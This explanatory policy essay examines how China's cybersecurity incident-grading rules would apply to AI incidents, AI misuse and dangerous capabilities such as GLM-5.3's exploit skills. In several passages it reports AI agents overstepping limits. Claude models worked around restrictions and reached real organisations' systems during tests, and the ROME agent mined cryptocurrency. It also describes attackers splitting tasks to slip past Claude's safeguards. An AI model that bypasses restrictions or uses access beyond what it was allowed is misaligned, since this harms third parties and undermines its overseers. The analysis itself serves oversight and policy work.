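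Anthropic also responded more strongly than a general grade would suggest. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Fortune reports that it was also changing its training, and had notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic was reacting to a pattern it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Grading a single event by its consequences doesn't capture such a pattern, even if the pattern is the main reason to worry.

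The case also shows how hard it can be to decide who should report. China's reporting form covers clues about the attacker, so it suits an operator that knows it is a victim. In Philadelphia, the police had the affected system but knew nothing about the event for 81 days, while the company with the evidence had suffered no harm to its own systems.

### When does the reporting clock start?

The reporting deadline runs from when an operator becomes aware of an incident. That moment is usually clear with an outage, but records of an AI system's misbehaviour may go unread for months.

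Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the example of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote) and disclosed them on 30 July 2026.

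The scan had missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August, while assembling records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

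Under the Chinese rule, the reporting deadline for the January incident would probably have been counted from August, when the company learned of it. This is fair to a company that searches its records carefully, but a company that never looks also benefits. Ordinary intrusions raise the same problem, but it is worse for AI misbehaviour because there may be no victim's complaint or broken server to prompt a search, and the proof may be one transcript among hundreds of millions.

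Automated review also makes it harder to say when a company became aware of an incident. Suppose a monitoring model flags a suspicious transcript at midnight on Friday, and an engineer reads the alert on Monday morning. If the company became aware at midnight, its four-hour deadline passed before anyone started work. If awareness requires a person, the company could gain time by leaving alerts unread. A regulator could reasonably count from the time when a competent team would have read the alert, but companies would want to know that in advance.

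The ROME team knew about the traffic immediately but discovered the agent's role only after the traffic had recurred over several runs. The Chinese procedure works fairly well in this case, because an operator can add the cause after its first report.

### One incident or many?

Investigators can count the same misbehaviour in several ways. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model acted outside the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The title refers to all nine runs as one incident.

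Anthropic's four earlier incidents are just as hard to count. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, in one of them Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs. If each run counted as an incident, the total would be at least seven. But all four occurred in tests from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models online, so an investigator could also count them as one incident with several victims.

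In China, whether an event counts as one incident or several could decide whether anyone has to report it. The numerical thresholds apply to each incident, so splitting an event can keep every part below them. Suppose a developer updates a model, the new version gives wrong refund advice in 30 companies' customer-service chatbots, and each company loses 400,000 yuan. Thirty separate incidents would each be graded general, but a single incident with losses of 12 million yuan would be graded relatively major, and somebody would have to report it within hours.

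It isn't obvious who would report the losses as one incident. The reporting duty falls on network operators, and each of the 30 companies operates its own service and sees only its own loss. The developer may be the only party that could connect the cases, but the losses happened to its customers. Grouping the cases by cause would make the fault easier to see, but it could turn years of unrelated complaints about a popular model into one very large incident. A time limit would reduce that risk, for example by grouping only failures from the same model version within a month.

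### Harm spread over many conversations

Some misbehaviour causes no identifiable event. Slides from NIST list sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with users too readily, and the encouragement of delusions or self-harm as examples of AI malfunction. After an update makes it slightly more agreeable, a companion chatbot might tell one user that his neighbours may really be spying on him and another that she no longer needs her medication. A reviewer who reads either conversation might see a poor answer but no incident, even though the update could do serious harm over a million conversations.

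The Chinese thresholds would miss most of this harm, because the service stays online and the victims' losses may be medical. The harm also has no clear beginning, because the company released the update on a particular day but the first victim might have become ill weeks later.

Companies may also lack the evidence they need to grade an incident. Microsoft notes that many organisations don't yet monitor AI systems for signals such as unusual patterns in their output, and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. AI services often keep few logs, delete them quickly and remove identifying details to protect users' privacy. These are good practices, but they make it harder to find out how many people saw a harmful answer, and so whether the incident reached a threshold of 100,000 affected people.

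### OWASP's criteria

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from the security organisation OWASP, tries to separate AI incidents from cyber incidents. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour or misbehaviour leads to unintended, harmful or risk-elevating outcomes. It therefore counts as an AI incident when an airline chatbot invents a refund policy, even though nobody attacked the chatbot.

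The guide divides an AI system into four layers and lists signs of AI compromise and ordinary cyber compromise for each.

| Layer | What it includes | A sign of AI compromise | A sign of cyber compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training data, parameters and behaviour | Accuracy suddenly drops for certain kinds of input | Model files are missing after unauthorised access |
| Implementation | Code and connections that build and run the model | A burst of queries seems designed to copy the model | Someone uses a login key without permission |
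| System | Servers, storage and computing power | Processors are busy without a legitimate job | Cryptocurrency-mining software is present |
| Runtime | Live inputs, outputs and actions | The model produces toxic or confidential output | A process gains more privileges than it should have |

These signs help a security team decide which specialists to call, but they don't cleanly separate the two kinds of incident. ROME's unexplained processor use and outbound connections are signs of AI compromise, while its mining is a sign of cyber compromise. The word "compromise" also suggests an attacker, as do many of the signs, such as unverified training data and attempts to copy a model. A team could therefore find several of the signs in ROME's case and still search for a hacker.

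OWASP's method for rating severity is more useful here because it includes damage to an AI system's function, so a model that produces harmful answers can score highly without going offline. Before declaring an incident, the team considers whether the event was an attack or a malfunction, how it affected the system's function and what harm it could do. The team then scores a declared incident from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, and the highest score becomes the overall rating, as in China's Grading Guide.

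OWASP also recommends estimating an incident's "blast radius", or everything it has affected, including each compromised version of the model, the services that rely on its output, and the number of users or business decisions the output has influenced. For the 30 customer-service chatbots, a team would start with the faulty model version and trace every company that used it. This would help solve the counting problem, although the developer would need its customers' cooperation.

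### How well do AI-specific types work?

In a 2026 study, Tuscano and Pagna Disso tested GenAI-IRF, a framework with its own six types of recurring generative AI incident and a structured set of response procedures. They built it from existing security guidance, including OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language models and NIST's general guide to incident response. The problems that motivated the framework include model manipulation, data theft, cascades of misinformation and prompts that give a user extra privileges.

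The researchers used design science, a method of building a tool for a practical problem and then evaluating it. They ran simulated incidents in controlled scenarios and asked AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies to review the framework. Incidents took less time to resolve with the framework than under baseline procedures. The framework scored 86.4 on the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and has an average of about 68.

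Agreement between raters was also high, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters were choosing among six equally common types, they would agree about 17% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed about 90% of the time.

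This is encouraging evidence that practitioners can apply AI-specific types consistently, but weaker evidence that the types would work in a case like ROME's. Raters in a simulated scenario receive a prepared set of facts, whereas the ROME team began with firewall alerts and the wrong explanation. Raters can also agree on a poor label, as they would if they all recorded ROME's mining as an attack and so misidentified its cause.

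### The case for keeping the existing categories

The standard's drafters could argue that the current categories are good enough. Officials could read "improper operation" to cover software agents as well as staff, and anything else can go under "other". An incident's type also doesn't have to indicate its cause, because the operator must analyse that in its final review.

The ROME case partly supports this argument. An ordinary firewall triggered the alert, and the engineers at first treated the event as a conventional incident. They still found the agent's role by comparing timestamps, a standard technique in security investigations. A special AI category might not have helped on the first morning, since nobody yet knew that an AI system was responsible.

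American officials haven't settled the matter either. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) considers how AI could fit into NIST's general guide to incident response. After listing malfunctions such as hallucination and sycophancy, Nelson asks whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different. The presentation also describes different roles for AI in different events, such as an attacker's target or a tool for more convincing phishing. Chinese officials could similarly keep the ten categories and record AI's role separately.

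Others see a larger difference. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, argues that existing frameworks don't adequately cover decisions whose reasons people can't observe, or abnormal behaviour they can't control. In *Expect the unexpected*, Google's Jolanda Kumakaw also separates cybersecurity incidents, which concern a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic.

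The argument for the existing categories is strongest when an agent visibly damages data or takes over computing resources, and weakest for harmful advice, where officials may struggle to find a damaged system. Even for agents, the label "improper operation" could mislead people who rely on the statistics. An official who sees a rise in these incidents might order more staff training when the cause was a new version of a popular agent. Recording AI's role would fix that, but it wouldn't change the grade. If an agent evaded its controls every week but no single episode caused much loss, each incident would still be graded general or never reach the regulator.

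## Can misuse of a working AI system be graded?

Chinese officials can grade misuse of AI when it damages somebody's network, systems or data. The victim has to report it, and the grade depends on what the victim lost. The company that runs the AI usually has no incident to grade, because its service worked normally. A deepfake fraud or a chatbot's help with a poison may get no grade, since either can happen without damaging a network, system or data.

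### The victim and the AI provider

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot run by a company in Hangzhou to write code for breaking into a hospital's computer network in Wuhan. The hospital loses patient records but knows nothing about the chatbot. The chatbot company has a record of the conversation, but its servers run normally and it loses nothing.

The Reporting Measures clearly cover the hospital but are less explicit about the chatbot company. In China Law Library's translation, operators must report "any cybersecurity incidents", with no express limit to incidents on their own networks. But the report must describe the organisation involved and its systems, details the chatbot company may not know. Another section only encourages outside organisations and individuals to report, and the CAC runs a hotline, 12387, that takes reports. The most natural reading is that the chatbot company may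 report the hospital's incident but doesn't have to.

The company may have a different duty under Article 14 of the CAC's 2023 interim measures on generative AI. Providers that discover a user doing something illegal with their service must respond, for example by restricting or ending the user's access, and must also keep records and tell the authorities. The hospital would then report the break-in and the chatbot company would report the user, but neither rule requires officials to match the two reports. Article 14 also has no severity grades and no deadline in hours.

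### AI-assisted intrusions

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless.

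Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. At one victim, it logged in with stolen credentials, extracted password data, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen information by its value to spies. This stage took Claude two to six hours and the human operator five to 20 minutes. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude also made up some of its findings, so the operators had to check its work.

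China rejected the accusation. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, criticised accusations made without evidence and said that China opposed hacking. Anthropic hadn't named the targets or explained how it identified the group, so outsiders couldn't easily check the attribution. The attribution doesn't affect an incident's grade, because the thresholds measure harm to the victim.

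If the targets had been Chinese, each organisation the group broke into would have had an ordinary network attack to report, provided the harm reached the relatively major grade. The attack fits well in the subcategory for advanced persistent threats. Organisations the group failed to break into would probably have had nothing to report.

A Chinese AI company in Anthropic's position could try to classify the operators' cover story as an attack on its model, though the operators didn't alter the model, steal the company's data or interrupt its service. Even if officials accepted this as an incident, they would struggle to grade it above "general" without counting the victims' losses.

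AI's role has little effect on the grade, as later intrusions show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks by a Russian espionage group and by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. The table applies the Chinese thresholds for leaked personal information to three of the victims.

| Victim | Data involved | Grade from the number of people alone |
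|---|---|---|
| Government technology authority in North Africa | More than 300,000 national identity records | General |
| Technology provider | Hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records | Relatively major, if at least 1 million people are affected |
| Airline | Access to systems with tens of millions of passenger records | Major, if the attackers took data on at least 10 million people |

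The first victim's grade could rise if the records counted as "important data". None of the grades would change if the attackers had worked without AI.

AI can make it harder to identify the user, though. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates stole companies' keys for paid AI services, and one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An AI provider that checked only the account name would have blamed the company whose key was stolen. That company would also have its own incident to grade, the theft of its credentials.

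One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. In China, the supplier and its customers might each have to grade the loss, and could assign different grades. The AI provider might be the only company outside the criminal group that could see the whole operation.

### Deepfake fraud

In April 2023 the legal representative of a technology company in Fuzhou received a video call from a fraudster who used AI to imitate a friend's face and voice. The fraudster asked for 4.3 million yuan as a deposit for a bid, and the victim sent it within ten minutes. Police in Baotou, who publicised the case, worked with a bank to block about 3.4 million yuan of it.

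The "online fraud" subcategory describes this event well, but the loss was below the 5 million yuan threshold for a relatively major incident. The Measures also weren't in force at the time. Under today's rules, the case would be a general incident at most, and nobody would have to report it to the CAC.

A large deepfake fraud could get the highest grade or no grade at all, depending on how officials read the definition in clause 3.4. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video conference with deepfakes of colleagues and then transferred HK$200 million, or about 180 million yuan. Arup later said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. Hong Kong has its own laws, but if the same fraud happened in Shanghai, the loss would be well above the 100 million yuan threshold for a particularly major incident. But if the fraud didn't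 harm any network, system, data or business application, it wouldn't meet the definition, and the threshold wouldn't apply.

Officials could give the online-fraud subcategory some effect by limiting it to frauds that involve a hacked account, a fake payment page inserted into a real site or altered records. The typical incident in the law firm CMS's summary, *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), is of this conventional kind, with hackers entering a company's network, stealing customer information and releasing it. Alternatively, officials could treat the company's payment process as a damaged "business application", although the process worked as designed once the employee approved the transfer.

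If the fraud counts, the defrauded company is the party most likely to have to report it, within four hours if it is an ordinary operator. The bank processed a payment its customer had authorised, the video platform carried a normal call, and the deepfake software did what its user wanted. A private person who loses their savings has no duty under the Measures unless they operate a network.

Sources differ on whether the Measures would at least require a report to the police. In China Law Library's translation, providers must immediately report "possible crimes". Zhong Lun describes a narrower duty to report when a cybersecurity *incident* may involve a crime. On that reading, the rule doesn't require a company to report a fraud if there was no incident, though most victims would call the police anyway to try to recover the money.

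### Help with a weapon or poison

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

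If a Chinese AI service gave this kind of help, no network would be damaged and no operator would have a loss to report. The closest category is "information content", and the voluntary Generative AI Response Guide might treat the answers as harmful content. The event would probably have no grade under the binding Measures.

Even a successful attack might not change that. Suppose someone follows a chatbot's advice to make a poison, pours it into a reservoir by hand and leaves 150,000 people without safe tap water. A cybersecurity incident that disrupts utilities for 100,000 people is normally graded relatively major, but that threshold doesn't apply here because the poisoner hasn't harmed a computer. Health authorities and the police would handle the poisoning under other emergency plans, and could well grade it as very severe. The chatbot's role might appear only in the police file. If the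 attacker had instead changed the settings in the waterworks' control system, the waterworks would have had to report a cybersecurity incident, perhaps within an hour.

The AI provider could still have to report the user under Article 14, but only if it decided that the user was doing something illegal. That is difficult in biology, where the same research can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research, including work on making bird flu better adapted to mammals, but withheld the scientists' identities and did not claim that they intended harm. A Chinese provider that saw similar requests from a government-funded laboratory might reasonably conclude that there was no crime to report.

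### Open-weight models and missing reporters

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. When a user runs it privately, the conversations aren't stored on the developer's servers. The user may technically be the system's operator, but is unlikely to report their own crime.

This affects who can notice misuse more than how severe its grade is.

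| Misuse | Who could notice if a company hosts the model | Who could notice if the user runs it privately |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | The victim and the AI provider | The victim |
| Deepfake fraud | The victim, the bank and the AI provider | The victim and the bank |
| Help with a weapon or poison | The AI provider | Possibly nobody until someone uses the weapon |

In the first two cases the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A cloud company that rents out processors might notice suspicious traffic, as Alibaba Cloud did when the ROME agent mined cryptocurrency, but it wouldn't normally read what users ask a model. The developer may hear about the misuse only from the press. Article 14 doesn't solve this, because it applies to companies that provide generative AI services to the public, and publishing a model's weights isn't clearly such a service.

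Anthropic found two cases in which a user combined Claude with a privately run model. A consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models on the customer's premises, so banning the consultant's account stopped the design work but not the platform. A researcher in China connected software for choosing military targets to a model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of these local models only because both users had also used Claude.

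### Should the police and content regulators handle misuse?

A Chinese official could argue that none of this is a fault in the grading scheme. The grades exist to help authorities contain damage to networks, and other authorities already deal with fraudsters, poisoners and people who spread rumours. If a fraudster clones a voice, the police can trace the money and arrest the caller, but a cybersecurity team has no system to repair. Grading every such fraud as a cybersecurity incident could also overwhelm the CAC with reports it can do little about.

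Recent enforcement supports this view. According to the OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026), police in Gansu and Henan issued warnings and administrative penalties to people who used AI to invent war reports and disaster news. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a nationwide campaign against AI-generated misinformation, impersonation and other harmful content, in which authorities removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. Officials can evidently punish such misuse without first treating each post as a cybersecurity incident.

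Police cases usually start with a victim or a suspect, whereas an AI provider may see one user attacking dozens of victims. Google has sued a China-based group that used its Gemini model to automate fake websites and messages, according to the OECD's *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Group for Using Gemini AI in Large-Scale Scams* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in the United States, lost millions in total to the group's scams. The average victim therefore probably lost far less than any Chinese threshold and had no way of knowing how many others there were.

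Providers can also compare users. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk users stood out by how they orchestrated their attacks, and no longer by their technical skill. Police who rely on victims' reports could miss this warning sign, because victims don't see how the attacker organised the AI's work.

A provider's view is also incomplete. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and the Yemeni group spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. In one of the biology cases, a platform that resold access to AI models used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Each provider had only part of the evidence, so a regulator that received reports from both would have been more likely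 to recognise the pattern.

The reply makes a good case for requiring providers to report patterns of misuse, but a weaker one for applying the existing grades to those reports. When a provider catches a user early, it may not know what the victims have lost, or whether anyone has lost anything yet, so the most useful reports could get the lowest grades.

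## Can a dangerous capability be graded before it causes harm?

A dangerous capability probably can't be graded before it causes harm under China's binding rules, because they define a cybersecurity incident by the harm it does. If a company's testers find that a model can break into well-protected software, the company has nothing to grade until someone uses it to do so. The rules also mention "threats" and "security hazards", which gives officials some room to argue otherwise. China already grades potential harm in other fields, including software flaws and mine safety, mostly with methods that don't involve estimating how likely a disaster is.

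### Is a threat enough to make an incident?

Clause 3.4 of GB/T 20986-2023 requires harm, but the standard also has a security-hazard category, and the CAC's Grading Guide lets officials grade incidents that pose a "threat" to national security or the public interest.

On a narrow reading, an event must do some harm before it counts as an incident, and the threat of further harm can then raise its grade. On a broad reading, a serious enough threat is an incident by itself.

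Suppose a company has an unreleased model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If an intruder copies the model's weights, the theft harms the company's data. Officials could grade the theft as particularly major under either reading, because of what the thief might do next. If the company's own testers discover the ability and nobody steals anything, there is an incident only under the broad reading, even if the company plans to publish the weights the following week.

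The broad reading has some support in the texts. In Morgan Lewis' translation, the Guide's general clauses cover a threat *or* an impact, and "threat" would add little if it meant only harm already done. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) says the grades are based on an incident's "potential adverse impact". The Beijing draft also lists a response manual for "network vulnerability incidents" alongside manuals for viruses and data tampering, so its drafters evidently expected staff to handle a flaw as an incident.

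The evidence for the narrow reading is stronger. The Beijing draft quotes an older national standard, GB/T 25069-2022, which defines an information security incident as involving events that *may* harm an organisation's assets. GB/T 20986-2023 could have used similar wording a year later, but it requires harm. In the Beijing draft's sample plan, staff who confirm a security hazard must fix it quickly to prevent an incident, which implies that the hazard is not yet an incident. The plan does grade a system with "serious security hazards" as a general incident, but only after an intruder has planted a backdoor or other malicious code in it.

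The Guide's conditions on data follow the same order. Someone must first steal, lose or alter the data, and officials then assess how serious a threat this poses. Under Chinese grading rules for data incidents at banks and insurers, a "threat or impact" (威胁或者影响) and disruption that "may" follow explicitly count, but the entries that use these words all start with compromised data. In China Law Library's translation of the Reporting Measures, operators are asked to describe "potential additional harm", so some harm must already have occurred.

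The Cybersecurity Law also ties grades to the harm done, and the national emergency plan has separate warning levels for threats. A company that reported only actual harm would therefore have a good legal defence, but an official could still use the broad reading to ask for a voluntary report.

### What happened with GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During the delay, it planned to strengthen its safety controls and let selected security partners try the model in controlled environments.

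Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but writes on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later training. The largest gains were in building attacks, which is a more dangerous skill than finding flaws.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
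|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find and confirm known vulnerabilities in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit flaws in hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Develop working attacks, with six hours for each of 869 tasks | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

These skills also work on real software. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. Axios reports that Z.ai considers more than 1,000 of the flaws its models have found to be critical or high-risk.

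On the day of the announcement, Z.ai had no outage, leak or financial loss to report, and the model was working well, so it had no incident on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, it might have had one. But because the finding met none of the numerical thresholds, the grade would have been "general" unless an official chose a higher one under the Guide's general clauses.

The table applies both readings to this finding and to three later events. Z.ai published the weights, but the theft and the attack are hypothetical.

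| Event | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's tests reveal the capability | No incident | Probably general, but open to argument |
| An intruder steals the weights during the delay | An incident, and the threat can raise its grade | Same |
| Z.ai publishes the weights | No incident | Probably general, but open to argument |
| An attacker uses the model to shut down a critical power network for seven hours | Particularly major | Same |

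The theft could get a higher grade than the publication, although publication gives the model to far more people. By late 2026 the download page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the model after the release.

Publication also has benefits, so it is awkward to call it an incident. According to Axios, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after guardrails stopped American models from helping. A grade based only on what attackers could do with GLM-5.3 would leave out its value to people who repair software.

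### Multiplying the loss by its probability

Officials could try to grade a dangerous capability by the loss they expect from it:

expected loss = probability of the disaster × loss if it happens

Suppose a model could help an attacker cause a blackout costing 50 billion yuan. The Guide doesn't cover expected losses, but officials could grade them using its thresholds for direct economic loss.

| Chance of the blackout | Expected loss | Grade |
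|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 million yuan | Particularly major |
| 0.1% | 50 million yuan | Major |
| 0.01% | 5 million yuan | Relatively major |
| 0.001% | 500,000 yuan | General |

At a 0.01% chance, the expected loss only just qualifies as relatively major. The capability would become major at 0.04% and particularly major at 0.2%. An expert who put the chance at 1 in 500 would therefore grade it two levels higher than one who put it at 1 in 10,000, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

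Settling their disagreement would take an enormous amount of evidence. Officials would need to see about 30,000 comparable model releases without such a blackout before they could be 95% confident that the chance per release was below 0.01%. (If the chance were exactly 0.01%, the probability of no blackouts in 30,000 releases would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) There are nowhere near that many comparable releases to study, and the models change every few months.

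Whether a company must report also depends on the period it uses. A 0.001% chance each month gives an expected monthly loss of 500,000 yuan, which doesn't require a report. Over a year, the chance is about 0.012% and the expected loss is 6 million yuan, which requires one. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could use the shorter period or estimate the yearly chance at 0.009%.

A company can still use expected loss to compare two of its own models if the same team estimates both in the same way. But expected loss is a poor basis for a legal duty, because the grade would depend mostly on a number the company had guessed.

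### Grading software flaws by how easy they are to exploit

Chinese evaluators already grade software flaws without estimating the probability of an attack. Their method comes from GB/T 30279-2020, the Standardization Administration of PRC's *Guidelines for categorization and classification of cybersecurity vulnerability* (2020), a voluntary standard that covers a flaw's potential harm. It has three groups of factors:

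- Exploitability: how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw, for example whether they need a password.
- Degree of influence: how badly an attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the target.
- Environmental factors: how much an attack costs, how hard the flaw is to repair and how many systems it affects.

An evaluator gives each factor a value by hand, then uses lookup tables to turn each group of factors into a rank, such as 1 to 9 for environmental factors. Another table combines the ranks into a final level. The "technical" method uses only exploitability and influence, while the "comprehensive" method also uses environmental factors.

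Both methods have four levels, which the English translation calls ultra-critical, high-critical, medium-critical and low-critical. An ultra-critical flaw can easily cause particularly serious consequences. A flaw that could cause serious consequences, but less easily, is medium-critical.

Suppose a flaw in hospital booking software lets anyone on the internet take over the system. It could get a high technical level because it is easy to exploit and can do a lot of damage. If the only hospital using the software keeps it on an isolated network, the comprehensive level may be lower. The evaluator can assign both levels without estimating the chance of an attack next year.

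A similar method would suit GLM-5.3 fairly well. Before publication, an attacker had to get past Z.ai's controls, so serious harm was possible but difficult, which suggests a medium level. After publication, anyone with enough computing power could run the model and try to remove its safeguards, so the level should rise. Hardware is still a barrier because the 753-billion-parameter model won't run on an ordinary laptop, but a criminal group could rent the processors.

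The method fits biology less well. Its influence factors measure damage to a computer system, which a model's instructions for a nerve agent don't cause, so evaluators would need to add factors for deaths and injuries. They would also need to rethink the repair factor, because Z.ai can't patch GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting software the way a company patches a software flaw. The skill came from the model's training, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

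China's 2021 rule on vulnerabilities in network products requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. If GLM-5.3 finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router, the company has to report it once it finds out. The rule doesn't require Z.ai to report that its model has become twice as good at exploiting such flaws.

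### Mine hazards and nuclear safety layers

China's work-safety law uses the same word for a hazard, 隐患 (literally "hidden danger"), as the security-hazard category in GB/T 20986-2023, but the law separates hazards from accidents. Workplace accidents have four grades, which depend on deaths, serious injuries and direct economic losses and have the same names as the cybersecurity grades. An accident that kills 30 people is "particularly major". Hazards have only two levels, general and major.

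A major accident hazard (重大事故隐患) is broadly one so dangerous and hard to fix that the business must stop some or all of its work to fix it. A hazard is also major if outside causes make it hard for the business to fix alone. Ministries publish criteria for each industry so that inspectors don't have to argue in every case about whether a hazard is major. For example, a coal mine has a major hazard if its annual output exceeds its approved capacity by 10% or more. An inspector can check this without calculating the chance of an explosion.

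Companies must look for hazards and tell the authorities how they are dealing with the major ones. Since 2021, a manager who defies an order to stop work over a major hazard can go to prison even if no one has been hurt, as long as there was a real danger of deaths or other serious consequences. Chinese law can therefore impose heavy duties based on potential harm, if the criteria are clear.

An AI criterion could combine a test result with a plan. For example, a developer might have a major hazard if its model gives novices correct instructions for a nerve agent and it intends to publish the weights. But criteria for AI would depend more on forecasts than the criteria for mines, which draw on decades of fatal accidents. They would also go out of date faster, since GLM-5.3 appeared only two months after GLM-5.2.

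The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which puts potential and actual harm on one scale. INES runs from level 0, an event with no safety significance, to level 7, a disaster such as Chernobyl. Officials rate an event by its effect on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and loss of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that prevent an accident.

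The last criterion can apply when nothing has escaped. In 1989 a fire at Spain's Vandellòs nuclear plant disabled several safety systems but released no radiation, and it was rated level 3. INES also covers defects that inspectors find before anything fails.

In one method for facilities other than operating power reactors, officials first estimate how bad the accident could be if every safety layer failed. They then count the remaining layers and read the level from a table.

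| Independent safety layers left | Worst case is level 5–7 | Worst case is level 3–4 | Worst case is level 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a company finds that its model can help make nerve agents. It keeps the model on its own servers, checks who its users are, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitors conversations. With these four layers of protection, the finding would get level 0. If the company publishes the weights, only the refusal training remains, and a user may be able to remove that by retraining the model. The level would then rise to 3.

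The count of safeguard layers is only meaningful if the layers are independent. If one prompt can both stop the model from refusing and disguise the conversation from the monitor, the company has fewer than four independent layers. Engineers have long tested whether two pumps can fail together, but they have much less experience testing this for two AI safeguards.

INES also caps a near miss at level 3 out of 7 when defence in depth is the only problem, however bad the outcome could have been. China could adopt a similar cap by reserving "particularly major" for harm that has happened. But INES exists mainly to explain events to the public, and officials can revise a rating as they learn more. A Chinese company has only hours to choose a grade, so it would need a simpler count.

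### Yellow and red lines

Some Chinese researchers have already set limits for AI capabilities. In 2025, Concordia AI and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models. The framework sets red lines for risks it treats as intolerable and yellow lines as early warnings.

The lines create three zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone normally and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The framework considers what a model can do, where people will use it and who might cause harm, so a high test score alone needn't put a model in the red zone.

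*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's first set of test results, covered seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the lower yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. But for biological risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

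*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the next major update, came out in February 2026. It reports tests of 13 models available by the end of January, including Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and expands the test of autonomous cyberattacks to 32 environments. In separate hacking puzzles, the models quickly solved easy and medium problems but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). When a first attempt failed, the models usually couldn't correct their mistakes.

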